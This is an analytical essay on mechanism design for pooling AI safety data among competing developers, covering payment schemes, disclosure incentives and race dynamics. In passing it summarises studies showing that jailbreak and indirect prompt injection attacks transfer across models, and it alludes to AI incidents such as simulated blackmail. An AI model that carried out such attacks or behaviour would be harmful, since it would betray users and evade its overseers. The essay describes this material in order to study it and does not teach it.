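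The models' forecasting errors are also correlated. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 between GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 between Claude and Gemini. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the average almost unchanged, at 0.78. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is inevitable because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The figures therefore overstate how far the models' own faults are correlated.

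*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) is a smaller and less conclusive study. It covers 46 questions from GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. All four models in the comparison got six of them wrong. GPT-4.1 and a Claude model sometimes chose the same wrong answer with high confidence, but one such comparison used only 12 questions that both had missed, and the result was not statistically significant. Flawed questions could also explain some of the agreement.

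Attacks that work on several models are closer to what a pool would contain than wrong answers on a test, which are only a rough guide to safety failures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a public competition in which people tried to make AI agents misbehave. Attacks that beat the more robust models tended to beat many others. Models from the same developer, such as Claude 3.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar weaknesses, and the less robust models were broadly vulnerable to attacks designed for other models.

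This pattern is less symmetrical than the 60% in the two-lab example. If an attack succeeds against a developer's robust model, that developer can infer that its competitors' models are probably vulnerable too. A developer with a weak model learns much less from its own failure, because a stronger model might well resist the same attack. Payments based on a single correlation figure would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

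A later competition gives some reason for caution about the size of the effect. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) studies attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. Participants could see what had worked on one model and adapt it for the next, which may make attacks look more transferable than they are. A few skilled people also had a large influence on the results. Differences in the number of attackers probably don't explain why some models held up better than others, since most models had 130 to 160 attackers each and the number had no clear link to the success rate.

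These studies measure how models behave, but a developer's type also includes its cost of sharing. Two developers may find the same fault, one in a test and the other after it has harmed customers. Their records would describe similar failures, but sharing them would carry very different legal risks. The correlation between developers' types is therefore probably weaker than the correlation between their models' errors, though nobody appears to have measured it.

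## Private values and what one developer's data reveal to another

The 1979 payments also depend on private values, meaning that a lab's payoff from a decision depends on its own type and not on anything that only other labs know. The two-lab example meets this condition because each lab knows its own net gain from pooling. With real safety data, the holder often knows better than the recipient how much the data are worth to the recipient. A lab that has found a way around its own safeguards can guess how much its rivals would gain from reading about it, but rivals who haven't seen the record can't.

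The formula requires private values because each lab is paid for its effect on the other labs, and that effect is calculated from the other labs' types. If the effect also depends on what the lab itself knows, the lab's own report enters directly into the calculation of its payment.

### A lab that sets its own price

Suppose lab A holds a record that is worth either $2 million or $10 million to lab B, with equal probability, and only A knows which. Sharing it costs A $1 million, so the labs jointly gain from sharing in either case. A's expected externality is B's gain, and the only evidence of that gain is A's report. A receives whatever value it reports, so it always reports $10 million. B then pays $10 million for a record that is worth $6 million on average.

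In this case the lie changes the payments but not the decision, and a flat price between 1 and 6 would suit both labs. The fact that A knows more than B therefore matters much less if full contribution is always efficient.

The problem is harder if the best decision depends on what the record is worth. Suppose only A knows its cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. A should share a minor record (worth 2) if its cost is below 2, and a major one (worth 10) if its cost is below 10. But if A's cost is 5, it has the same options and payoffs whichever record it holds, so no payment based on its report can make it share the major record and keep the minor one unless it is indifferent.

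The labs do best by setting a single price of 6. A then shares any record that costs it less than 6, and the labs gain 1.5 on average, compared with about 2.2 if they always made the right decision. A shares some minor records that cost more than they are worth and keeps some major ones that it should share.

The problem is even worse if major records cost more to share. Suppose that sharing a minor record costs A 3 and sharing a major one costs 6, so that A should share only the major one. A will share a major record only if it receives at least 6 more for sharing than for staying silent. But at that price, if A had a minor record, it would claim that the record was major, share it and gain at least 3. If major records cost less to share, a single price between the two costs would work, but records of serious failures probably cost more.

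### Jehiel and Moldovanu's impossibility result

Jehiel and Moldovanu (2001), in *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations*, prove that this difficulty is general. Economists say that participants have interdependent values if one participant's payoff depends on what another knows. The 1999 working-paper version of the article assumes that:

- each participant's payoff is the value of the decision to it plus any money it receives;
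- each participant's private information can vary continuously and is independent of everyone else's;
- values change in proportion to the private information, although Jehiel and Moldovanu say the argument extends to more general cases;
- payments depend only on what participants report about their information.

Suppose one participant knows something that affects the best decision and another's payoff, but not its own. Then no scheme can both keep everyone honest and always reach the best decision. This holds even if payments don't have to balance and participation isn't voluntary, so a sponsor with unlimited money couldn't solve the problem.

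Another theorem covers information that affects its owner as well as others. Suppose the labs have only enough staff to pool either jailbreak records or records of agents' mistakes, and A has a private estimate of how useful each would be. A one-point rise in its jailbreak estimate raises A's own gain from that project by 1 and the labs' total gain by 3. A one-point rise in its estimate for agents' mistakes raises A's gain by 1 and the total by 2. If both estimates rise by a point, A's preference between the projects stays the same, but the total gain from the jailbreak project rises by 1 more than the total gain from the other. Payments can make A reveal the difference between its two estimates, but the group needs to know three times the jailbreak estimate minus twice the estimate for agents' mistakes.

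The best decision is compatible with honesty only if the two ratios match. They do when values are private or when A's information affects every participant equally, and otherwise only by coincidence.

A more useful exception applies when each participant's information is a single number. An efficient scheme then exists if a rise in the number favors the same decisions for its owner as for the group. The records that cost 3 and 6 fail this test because a major record, which costs more, makes A less willing to share but raises the labs' combined gain from sharing from −1 to 4.

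Two other ways around the problem depend on how the labs' information overlaps. Jehiel and Moldovanu suspect that efficient schemes are sometimes possible when types are correlated, though the payments could again be very large. McLean and Postlewaite, in *Informational size and two-stage mechanisms*, describe small changes to the Clarke payments that restore the incentive to report honestly if participants are "informationally small", meaning roughly that each one's information adds little to what the others know together. A lab might qualify if its failures resemble everyone else's, but not if it has the only record of a new kind of failure, which is the record the others most need.

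### Paying after recipients have used the data

B doesn't stay ignorant forever. Once it has read the record and applied the fix, it has a better idea of what the record was worth. Mezzetti (2004), in *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, uses this to get around the impossibility result by delaying the payments. For A's record, the scheme would work as follows:

1. A reports its cost and the record's value to B, and the labs share the record if the value exceeds the cost.
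2. B uses the record and learns what it is worth.
3. B reports that value. A receives the amount that B reports, and B pays the amount that A claimed at the start.

If A's cost is 5 and the record is worth 10, A receives 10 and gains 5. If the record is worth only 2, A would receive 2, so it reports the low value and keeps the record. A's payoff now equals the labs' combined gain, so A always wants the right decision, and the average gain rises from 1.5 to the full 2.2. B pays what the record is worth to it and breaks even, so neither lab loses by joining.

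Mezzetti shows that an efficient scheme of this kind always exists when types are independent, however many things each participant knows. Kunimoto and Zhang (2019) list a balanced budget among the scheme's properties. In an earlier working paper, *Auction Design with Interdependent Valuations*, Mezzetti (2003) points out that B needn't learn the exact value of the record, as long as B's experience reflects that value correctly on average and the participants are risk neutral.

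However, the budget balances only if both labs are honest. If A claims 10 for a record worth 2 and B reports 2, then B pays 10, A receives 2, and 8 is left over. The labs can't return the 8 to B, because B's net payment would then equal its own report and B would always report zero.

B's payment therefore has to be independent of its report, which gives B no reason either to lie or to tell the truth. *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations* calls this a major weakness, since honesty in the second stage is "by assumption". B may be less likely than a neutral recipient to be honest out of habit, because it competes with A and every dollar it reports goes to A. If A expects B to report zero every time, A never shares, and B can't do better by changing its reports. This is also an equilibrium, and Mezzetti acknowledges that honesty isn't the only one.

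The same critique offers a modified scheme that gives recipients a strict incentive to be honest in the second stage, but the modified scheme is no longer subgame perfect. Subgame perfection requires each participant's plan to remain their best choice at every later point, even after somebody has departed from the plan.

B may also have trouble knowing how much it benefits from safety data, because most of the benefit is accidents that don't happen. B could try the attack described in A's record on its own model before and after applying the fix, and count how often the attack succeeds. An outside tester could do this instead, so that the payment didn't depend on B's own report. Turning the result into dollars would still require estimating what the prevented attacks would have cost B.

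### When a report shows how advanced its owner is

B may learn something about A itself from one of A's records. Dangerous capabilities appear more often in advanced models, so a report of one suggests that A is ahead, and B may respond by speeding up its own research. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models this response as a game between two labs.

1. Lab A privately learns whether its model has a dangerous capability, whether its research has reached an advanced stage, and what it would cost to report the danger. It can prove a danger that exists but can't invent one.
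2. If there is a danger, A either publishes a warning or stays silent. A warning proves the danger without describing A's progress, and outside defenders use it to make an accident less likely.
3. Lab B sees the warning or the silence, and either keeps to its planned pace or accelerates.

Lab A gains *b* from a warning, which is its own benefit from the lower accident risk plus any reward for reporting. It also bears a reporting cost *k*. If B accelerates, A loses K_H when A is advanced and a smaller amount, K_L, when A isn't, because an advanced lab has a more valuable lead to protect.

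B's gain from accelerating is *v* − *c* after silence about a model with no danger, and *v* − *c* − *h* if there is a danger. The value of catching up, *v*, is higher if A is advanced (v_H) than if it isn't (v_L). The cost of accelerating is *c*, and *h* is the extra risk of rushing when the danger is real. After a warning, B therefore accelerates only if it thinks that the probability of A being advanced is at least

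u = (c + h − v_L) / (v_H − v_L).

In Ding's numerical example, v_H is 10, v_L is 0, and *c* and *h* are both 3, in arbitrary units, so the threshold is 60%. Of the labs that find a danger, 70% are advanced. If these labs all reported equally often, B would accelerate after every warning.

Advanced labs report warnings less often than other labs. Let *x* be the probability that B accelerates after a warning. In the example, acceleration costs an advanced lab 3 and any other lab 1, so an advanced lab reports if its reporting cost is below *b* − 3*x*, and any other lab reports if its reporting cost is below *b* − *x*. When *b* is 4 and *x* is between 1/3 and 1, a lab with a reporting cost of 3 publishes its warning if it isn't advanced and withholds the same evidence if it is.

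This selection limits how often B accelerates. If B always accelerated, too many advanced labs would stay silent for acceleration to be worthwhile, whereas if B never did, enough would report to make it worthwhile. In equilibrium, exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced labs, which leaves B indifferent between accelerating and not. In the example, this gives *x* = *b*/6.6 until *b* reaches 6.6, when B accelerates every time.

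If *b* is no more than K_L, there is also an equilibrium in which nobody reports because everyone expects B to accelerate. Ding rules it out with a standard argument. The labs with the most to gain from reporting anyway are those that aren't advanced, so B should infer that an unexpected warning comes from one of them and keep to its plan.

### What rewards do to reporting and to the race

A reward brings in more warnings but also makes B accelerate after more of them. In the example, reporting costs are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12, and one project in five has a dangerous capability. A warning lowers the probability of an accident by 3 percentage points, and acceleration after a dangerous finding raises it by 4. In the table below, the figures for the two larger rewards are Ding's, and those in the other two columns come from the same formulas.

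| Reward for reporting | 0 | 1.725 | 3.25 | 6.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced labs that report a danger | 3.4% | 11.3% | 18.2% | 33.3% |
| Other labs that report a danger | 5.3% | 17.5% | 28.3% | 50.0% |
| All projects that lead to a warning | 0.8% | 2.6% | 4.2% | 7.7% |
| Probability that A is advanced, given a warning | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60.9% |
| Probability that B accelerates, given a warning | 11% | 38% | 61% | 100% |
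| Change in accident probability, in percentage points | −0.020 | −0.039 | −0.024 | +0.077 |

Without a reward, voluntary warnings always lower the accident risk in this model. A suffers from accidents too, so it accepts the costs of reporting only if the warning prevents more risk than B's reaction adds. A reward removes this guarantee because A may report for the money. The reward of 1.725 minimizes the risk. Warnings do more harm than good once B accelerates more than 75% of the time. If A bore a large enough share of the harm from an accident, the best reward would be zero.

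A sponsor might not notice that its reward was too high, because it would see more warnings, all of them true, and the proportion from advanced labs would stay at 60%. The proportion stays at exactly 60% only if rivals have the same costs of acceleration. If their costs differ, it rises a little with the reward, but less than it would if rivals didn't react.

Ding also adds a confidential channel that reaches defenders but not B. Suppose a confidential report lowers the accident probability by 2 points rather than 3, and both kinds of report earn the reward of 3.25. The public warning then brings A only 0.25 more than the confidential one. Since an advanced lab loses 3 when B accelerates, such labs would stop using the public channel if B accelerated more than 0.25/3, or about 8%, of the time. The probability of acceleration after a public warning drops from 61% to 8%.

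About a third of the advanced labs that report now do so confidentially, while the others still report publicly. The share of dangers that advanced labs report rises from 18% to 31%, and the reduction in accident risk grows from 0.024 to 0.159 percentage points. Raising the reward for both channels equally doesn't bring back the acceleration, because the difference between the two rewards stays at 0.25.

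### What Ding's model implies for a pool

A pool keeps records from the public but gives them to competitors, whose reaction causes the harm in Ding's model. In this respect, a pool is closer to the public warning than to the confidential channel.

Full contribution could strengthen the reaction. If every lab had to show B every dangerous finding, 70% of the reports would come from advanced labs and B would always accelerate. By Ding's formulas, the accident probability would rise by 0.2 percentage points from a baseline of 3.6%. If every finding went only to defenders, the probability would fall by 0.4 to 0.6 points, depending on how many defenders the reports reached. The increase comes from the assumption that acceleration adds more risk than a warning removes. Ding's numbers are illustrations, not estimates.

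The pool's manager could remove the contributor's name and pass on only the fix, but the payments might reveal who contributed it. With two labs, lab B can work out lab A's expected externality from its own bill. With six labs under the 1979 formula, each lab can work out only the sum of the other five labs' expected externalities, which hides the source much better. Everyone could still infer from large payments that some lab had found something important.

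Acceleration also affects which gains the payments should reward. B's gain from a record may include profit from catching up with A as well as the benefit of a safer model. A formula that counted both would pay A partly for speeding up the race.

Ding's model has one sender, one rival and a danger that is either present or absent, whereas in a pool every lab both sends and receives, and a lab that is ahead has little reason to chase the others. Many records also reveal little about progress. The false murder tip, for example, came from a small model already on the market. On the other hand, Ding deliberately leaves out technical detail, and real records contain plenty of it that could help a rival directly.

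Evidence that labs react this way is thin. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software, and OpenAI's chief executive later called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Ding notes that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. In a clearer case, OpenAI says it started work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere, though it was responding to news of progress rather than a safety warning.

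### Sharing data with a direct competitor

Shared data can also help a rival win customers, regardless of what the data reveal about their owner. In *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023) study two firms whose costs fall as they get more data. The firms can swap either all their data or none. Each benefits from the other's data but loses if its rival becomes much stronger. They find that firms are more willing to swap if their products differ more, or if the learning task is harder, so that extra data stay useful for longer.

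A firm's willingness to share also depends on how much data it holds relative to its rival. Suppose the part of a firm's costs that data can remove is inversely proportional to the amount of data, and firms compete by choosing how much to produce. Tsoy and Konstantinov's formula then implies that a firm with a moderately similar product will swap only if its rival holds more than a third of their combined data. For nearly identical products, the threshold is about 41%. If the firms can bargain over partial sharing, the one with less data offers all of it, while a firm with ten times its rival's data and a fairly similar product would share only about 0.1% of its own.

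Colin-Mourre, Garrido-Lucero and Loiseau (2026), in *Pareto-Optimal and Strategyproof Data-Sharing Between Competitors*, assume that firms compete on the accuracy of their models and can't pay each other for data. A firm's profit is its accuracy multiplied by its market share, which depends on how accurate its model is compared with the others. They prove that full sharing always gives the highest total profit, but expect firms to resist it because it strengthens their competitors. Payments between firms could change this outcome.

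For example, suppose a large firm's model is 80% accurate and a small firm's is 40% accurate, and customers divide in proportion to accuracy. The large firm's profit is ⅔ × 0.8 = 0.53, and the small firm's is ⅓ × 0.4 = 0.13. If pooling their data makes both models 85% accurate, each earns ½ × 0.85 = 0.425. The large firm loses about 0.11 and the small one gains about 0.29, so a payment of 0.2 from the small firm to the large one leaves both better off. The payment is easy to set because everyone knows the accuracies. If only the large firm knew how much its data would help, it could exaggerate the benefit, as A did with its record.

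Full sharing may also break down because some firms prefer to share within a smaller group. In *The Stability of Data Exchange in Competitive Markets*, Tang, Ray Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) study when an exchange is stable, meaning that no group of firms could do better by leaving and sharing only among themselves. They find that a stable exchange always exists if every customer chooses the most accurate model, but may not exist if customers divide among firms according to accuracy.

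If six identical firms have market shares proportional to the data they receive, full exchange gives each firm one sixth of the market. If four leave to exchange data among themselves, each gets data from three others, while the remaining two get data only from each other. Each of the four then has 3/14 of the market, 29% more than before. Tang and colleagues show that a stable exchange exists again if firms in a group split their revenue equally, but competition authorities would probably object to rival AI developers doing that. The result also concerns market share alone, which one firm can gain only at another's expense. AI developers would lose less from one another's safety improvements if customers cared more about other features.

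Nguyen, Van Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Cooperate to Compete*, come closer to balanced payments among competitors. They model organizations that train a shared model without exchanging raw data, each deciding how much artificial data to generate for the training. Stronger competition reduces both the amount they generate and their total welfare. Payments between each pair of organizations partly reverse this, and the payments balance if each competes equally strongly with the other. They favor organizations whose models have lower estimated error on their own data, so no organization has to report what its contribution is worth to a rival. But the error is only a rough stand-in for that value, and a lab's accuracy on its own data would be a poor measure of how useful its incident records were to other labs.

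## Knowledge that can be hidden but not invented

When lab A held a record worth either $2 million or $10 million to lab B, A always claimed $10 million because nobody could contradict it. Suppose instead that sharing a record shows everyone what it is worth. B can then offer $2 million for a minor record and $10 million for a major one, and A will share whenever its cost is below the record's value, which is exactly when the labs gain from sharing. A could still pass off a major record as a minor one, but it would only lose money. Jehiel and Moldovanu's impossibility result doesn't apply here, because it covers payments that depend only on what participants say.

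Economists who study joint research often assume that a firm can conceal knowledge but can't exaggerate it. Under that assumption, d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet (1998) proved a theorem in *Knowledge as a public good* that is the closest published result to a balanced pool of safety data.

### The 1998 theorem

A group of firms wants an innovation that is worth a known sum, *V*, to the group as a whole. The model has five steps:

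1. Each firm privately learns its level of knowledge, a number on a common scale.
2. All the firms reveal a level at the same time. A firm can reveal any level up to its own, but nothing higher.
3. Each firm combines what the others revealed with everything it knows itself, including anything it hid.
4. Each firm chooses how hard to work on the innovation, and no other firm can observe this choice.
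5. Everyone sees which firms succeeded, and a contract signed at the start divides *V* according to the successes and the revealed levels.

The third step fits a data pool well. Balance has a slightly different meaning here, because the payments must add up to *V* if any firm succeeds and to zero if none does. The firms therefore divide a common income, whereas the 1979 transfers only move money between participants.

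The theorem rests on five assumptions:

- **A1.** Effort is costly, and more knowledge makes any level of effort cheaper.
- **A2.** The pooled level of knowledge rises with what each firm contributes.
- **A3.** Each firm either succeeds or fails, and its chance of success depends only on its own effort. One success earns *V*, and further successes add nothing.
- **A4.** Costs have a shape that makes it efficient for all the firms working on the innovation to aim for the same probability of success.
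- **A5.** A firm's own knowledge tells it nothing about how much the others know.

If all five conditions hold, some balanced contract makes it an equilibrium for every firm to reveal everything it knows and then work as hard as the group would want.

Full disclosure is always efficient in this model, because knowledge only lowers costs and sharing it costs nothing directly. The model does not include the legal risk and redaction work that AI developers face.

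### Hiding a record and then working harder

Suppose labs A and B are each trying to develop a safeguard worth $12 million to them jointly. Each lab has an even chance of holding one useful record. Reaching a probability of success *p* costs a lab *Kp*²/2 million dollars, where *K* depends on how many records the lab knows.

| Records known to both labs | *K* | Efficient probability of success for each lab | Labs' total net gain |
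|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 1/6 | 2 |
| One | 36 | 1/4 | 3 |
| Two | 24 | 1/3 | 4 |

If the labs reveal two records, a simple rule leads both to make the right effort. They split the 12 equally if either succeeds, and a lab that succeeds also receives 4 from the other. A therefore gets 10 if only A succeeds, 2 if only B does, and 6 if both do. Raising A's chance of success by one percentage point is then worth 0.08 to A, the same as its value to the two labs together.

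This rule works only because everyone can see which labs succeeded. If the labs could see only whether a safeguard existed, each would need to gain the full 12 from a success to have the right incentive, but there is only 12 to divide among them.

The same rule gives a lab a small reason to hide its record. Suppose B reveals a record and A hides one. B knows less, so it aims for a 25% chance of success rather than 33%. A also gets a bonus of 4.5 for succeeding, which is set as if A had no record. A uses its hidden record to aim for 37.5%, and its expected profit rises from 2 to about 2.06. If B has no record, hiding raises A's expected profit from 1.5 to about 1.56. A workable contract has to rule out every such combination of hiding knowledge and changing effort.

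### A proof that doesn't produce a contract

d'Aspremont and colleagues treat the payments as unknowns in a long list of linear conditions. Each way a firm could deviate gives an inequality, which requires that the deviation not pay. Each combination of revealed levels and outcomes gives an equation, which requires that the payments balance. Because the model has finitely many levels of knowledge and effort, the list is finite.

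A theorem by the mathematician Ky Fan says that such a list has a solution unless some weighted combination of its conditions is contradictory, such as "zero is at least one". The proof takes any combination in which the payments cancel out and shows that it is harmless:

1. The weights on the balance equations must all be zero. This step uses independent beliefs and the fact that everyone can see each firm's success or failure separately.
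2. What remains compares the costs that firms save by deviating with the value that the group loses. The efficient plan already maximizes value minus cost, so the savings can't exceed the loss, and no contradiction arises.

A suitable contract must therefore exist, but the proof gives no formula for the payments and no limit on their size. d'Aspremont and colleagues leave constructing an explicit mechanism as an open problem, and also mention the difficulty of getting firms to participate.

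If the labs sign before they know what they hold, an explicit contract is fairly easy to find, although the paper doesn't give one. In the example, each lab could pay the other 0.1 for each record the other reveals. Hiding a record would then lose a lab 0.1 and gain it about 0.06, so both labs would reveal everything. The payments balance because each lab funds the other's reward, as in the 1979 mechanism. With more levels of knowledge, the same approach works if the reward rises steeply enough with the level revealed.

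This contract doesn't need A5, because a lab that hides knowledge loses money whatever it believes about its rival. But the contract depends heavily on the rule that labs can't invent knowledge. If they could, each would make up records to collect the 0.1.

### When the best-informed firm's knowledge is enough

The 1998 theorem secures participation only ex ante, before firms know their own levels. A designer can charge every firm except one a fixed fee equal to its expected profit and give the proceeds to the remaining firm. No firm then expects a loss when it signs. In the example, B's fee would be 1.5. If B later found that it had no record, its expected profit before the fee would be only 1.2, so it would expect to lose 0.3 overall and would want to leave.

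Different fees would avoid the loss in this case, but not in every case. A firm can profit from knowledge it hides, so a contract must leave the firm at least as much as it could gain by hiding it. When every firm's knowledge matters, these minimums may add up to more than the group has to divide, which is the usual difficulty with voluntary payments for public goods.

The difficulty disappears if the best-informed firm knows everything useful that the others know. *Licensing and the Sharing of Knowledge in Research Joint Ventures* (Bhattacharya, Glazer and Sappington, working paper 1991, journal article 1992) describes an explicit contract for this case. One of its motivating examples is MCC, an American computer research consortium whose founding companies were at first reluctant to send it their best researchers.

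Suppose A turns out to be better informed than B and reveals enough to bring *K* down to 24 for both labs. The contract then works as follows:

- B pays A an entry fee of 1.33 before starting work.
- If B succeeds, it sells the safeguard, keeps 8 and pays A 4. A stays out of the market even if it has succeeded too.
- If only A succeeds, A keeps the whole 12.

B breaks even on average and A expects 4, the labs' entire net gain from sharing, so A reveals all it knows. If B were better informed, the roles would be reversed. Neither lab expects a loss even after both levels are known, so participation is secure ex post, at least until the research succeeds or fails. The fees depend on what the better-informed lab reveals, not on anyone's beliefs, so the designer needs no probabilities. *Cooperation in R&D*, a survey by Bhattacharya, d'Aspremont and colleagues (2012), describes the result as a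 special case of the 1979 mechanism.

The entry fee might be unaffordable or look anticompetitive. Bhattacharya and colleagues show that firms still reveal everything without it if each would have at least a 1/*N* chance of success with the lowest level of knowledge, where *N* is the number of firms. Disclosure can fail when superior knowledge is rare and valuable, as a record of an entirely new kind of failure would be, because the leading firm then earns more by keeping its advantage. *Sharing Productive Knowledge in Internally Financed R & D Contests*, a companion paper from 1990, examines contracts that fund all rewards from the innovation's proceeds. In its simpler setting, the best contract always achieves full sharing but sometimes leads to inefficient effort.

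Both the 1992 and 1998 results treat a firm as willing to join if it expects not to lose money. This is a weak condition, because a developer that refuses can carry on with its own research. In the example, B breaks even by joining, so it would stay out if it could earn anything alone.

### Bargaining between two rivals

A later model compares joining to continuing alone. *Bargaining and Sharing Innovative Knowledge* (d'Aspremont, Bhattacharya and Gérard-Varet, 2000) models two firms racing for a patent. Everyone knows which firm is ahead, but only the leader knows by how much. The leader can reveal some or all of its knowledge for a license fee, which the follower pays only if it wins the race.

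Suppose the patent is worth 100, and the leader makes such discoveries at a rate of 3 per decade and the follower at a rate of 1. Both discount future money at about 10% a year, or a rate of 1 per decade. If they don't share, the leader expects 100 × 3/(3 + 1 + 1) = 60 and the follower expects 20. Full disclosure raises the follower's rate to 3. The invention then arrives sooner on average, and the combined expected value rises from 80 to 85.7.

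A license fee of 40% of the prize leaves the leader with exactly 60 and gives the follower the whole gain. A fee of about 53% gives the gain to the leader. Any fee in between makes both better off.

Partial disclosure is unattractive to the leader. Under the schedule that produces the 40% fee, a leader that raises the follower's rate only to 2 earns a fee of 25% and expects 58.3, less than it would get from revealing nothing. d'Aspremont and colleagues prove that for any division of the gain between the two firms, some fee schedule leads to full disclosure whatever the leader knows. The division depends on who makes the offers. If the follower proposes the fees, it can capture the entire gain, even without knowing what the leader knows.

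These results avoid the usual conflict between efficiency and voluntary participation, but they require fees that depend on who wins. If the follower paid whether or not it won, the leader might sometimes prefer to reveal only part of its knowledge.

They also need protection against exaggeration. A leader with a rate of 2 expects 50 under the lowest fees. If it could pass its knowledge off as worth a rate of 3, it would collect 40% rather than 25% and expect 56. The paper argues that firms would easily detect this, for example by measuring a technique's error rate on artificial samples, and that a court could verify the quality of the disclosed knowledge once the licensee had made the invention.

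### What AI developers would divide

In the 1998 model, firms don't mind helping a rival succeed because the contract covers the whole prize, but AI developers keep most of their prize outside any such agreement. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models each lab as counting only its own share of the common danger while keeping the full benefit of getting ahead.

Suppose that revealing a record in the two-lab example also loses its holder a lead over competitors worth 2. A reward of 2.1 per record would still make both labs reveal everything, but each record adds only 1 to their joint gain from the safeguard. The contract would therefore achieve full contribution but leave the labs worse off than if they had kept their records.

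Savings from avoided accidents could give developers a common income. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, suggests in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) that developers be required to insure against catastrophic risks, ideally through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Compulsory membership would in effect make the developers partners in a joint venture on safety research. The mutual could refund premiums according to each member's claims and the data that member had revealed. Each claim comes from a single company, so the contract could distinguish one member's results from another's.

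However, Trout is writing about rare disasters, and several years without one would be weak evidence of how careful any member had been. He also doubts that such an insurer would form without government intervention.

A safeguard that passes an agreed test would be easier to observe. According to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the three companies hope to launch their own safety standards body by early 2027. Such a body could run the test, but setting standards doesn't by itself create income for its members to divide.

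### How the other assumptions fare

A1 is the safest of the five. A developer that has read about a failure can usually prevent it more cheaply than one that has to discover it.

A2 fits less well because it puts all knowledge on a single scale. Two labs at the same level might hold copies of the same record, or they might hold records of two unrelated failures. Pooling would help only in the second case.

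Some safety knowledge resembles the 1992 model. Once one developer has a complete remedy for blackmail in simulated companies, a rival with half a remedy probably has little to add. Incident records are more cumulative. Developers can learn different things from the false murder tip and the message board that OpenAI's models improvised, so neither record makes the other redundant. Developers could perhaps license remedies one fault at a time, with the best-informed lab as the seller, and keep the harder 1998 arrangement for incidents. Nobody appears to have measured how much safety knowledge falls into each group. Bhattacharya and colleagues warn that when firms' knowledge is complementary, it may be hard even to tell which firm revealed the most.

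A3 does not hold literally, because a safeguard that stops 90% of attacks is neither a success nor a failure. d'Aspremont and colleagues call the division into success and failure special. An agreed pass mark would restore that division, but labs might then work toward the mark rather than toward safety. A4 is mainly a mathematical convenience, and no one seems to have tested it for safety research.

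A5 is probably false, because different developers' models often fail in the same way. This may matter less here than it does for the 1979 payments, because steep rewards for disclosure work whatever labs believe about one another.

A more serious problem is the unnumbered assumption that everyone knows each firm's costs. AI developers don't know one another's legal exposure, so a reward for disclosure, like a fixed price, would bring in some records that cost more to share than they are worth or leave out some that should be shared.

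### Whether a lab can exaggerate

Ding likewise rules out invented dangers, and for some safety data this is reasonable. If A reveals a prompt that defeats its model's safeguards, B can test it on its own model within minutes. A failed attempt wouldn't prove that A had lied, because the models differ, but a successful one would show that the record was useful.

Incident records are easier to fake. Usually only the developer has the logs, and a language model can easily write a convincing transcript of a near miss. A pool that pays for incident records would therefore have to check them against something other than the contributor's account.

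A lab can also inflate its contribution without inventing anything. It could split one failure into ten records, test a model in increasingly strange situations until it misbehaves, or present what it learned from a rival as its own discovery. The 1992 contract limits the last of these by having all the firms disclose at once and paying only the leader, but it needs an impartial overseer to certify the leader. Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest a government official with research skills, and mention that engineers from Japan's trade ministry helped run a national chip consortium.

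Hiding data can do more damage than it does in any of these models, where a firm that conceals something only looks less knowledgeable and whatever it reveals is still useful. Suppose a lab tests a safeguard ten times, reports the nine passes and withholds the one failure. Every record in the pool is true, yet a rival that adopts the safeguard may be worse off than if it had seen no data.

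## Checking what is contributed

If payments depend on what the pool receives, a lab that withholds a failed test earns as much as one with nothing to hide. A lab can contribute less than everything in four ways:

- it leaves out records that it holds;
- it alters records or invents them;
- it never runs a test that would have produced a record;
- it doesn't know that an incident occurred.

Payments can reduce omissions if a lab earns more from each genuine record than the record costs to share, as in the contract for two labs under the 1998 theorem. A reward for results can also pay for tests that a lab would otherwise skip. But both work only if someone can tell a genuine record from a false one.

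A lab can't report an incident it doesn't know about, but a large enough reward could lead it to search for one. Suppose an incident record costs lab A $5 million to share and is worth $8 million to the other labs. Searching A's logs would cost $1 million and has an even chance of finding an incident. If the reward is $6 million, A shares any incident it already knows about, but it doesn't search for more, because a search would bring it only 0.5 × (6 − 5) = $0.5 million on average, less than the search costs. The reward has to reach $7 million before A searches, even though the group would gain from the search. In practice A would also want to find its own faults to fix them, which may be the stronger reason to search.

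### Silence as bad news

An argument that economists call unraveling suggests that omission should disappear without enforcement. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made it in separate 1981 papers about sellers who can prove how good a product is but can't exaggerate.

Suppose each lab tests its safeguards against the same set of attacks and blocks between 0% and 100% of them, with every score equally likely. A lab can publish its true score or say nothing, and customers judge a silent lab by the score they expect it to have. If every lab stayed silent, customers would assume each had scored 50%, so labs that scored above 50% would publish. Customers would then know that the silent labs had scored below 50% and assume 25%, so labs between 25% and 50% would publish too. This continues until only a lab that scored 0% has no reason to publish.

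Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that the argument fails if outsiders can't tell whether a silent party has anything to disclose. Suppose 10% of labs have never run the test. Labs that scored below about 24 say nothing, and customers assume 24 for every silent lab. This is correct on average, because the silent labs include both untested labs, which would average 50, and tested labs, which average 12. Even if only 1% of labs are untested, those that scored below about 9 stay silent. The hidden results are always the worst ones, and other labs could probably learn the most from those.

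Incident records are a harder case because unraveling starts with the best labs proving how good they are, and a lab can't prove that it had no incidents. A lab with a clean history and a lab hiding ten incidents look the same because both report none, and a lab that publishes three looks worse than either.

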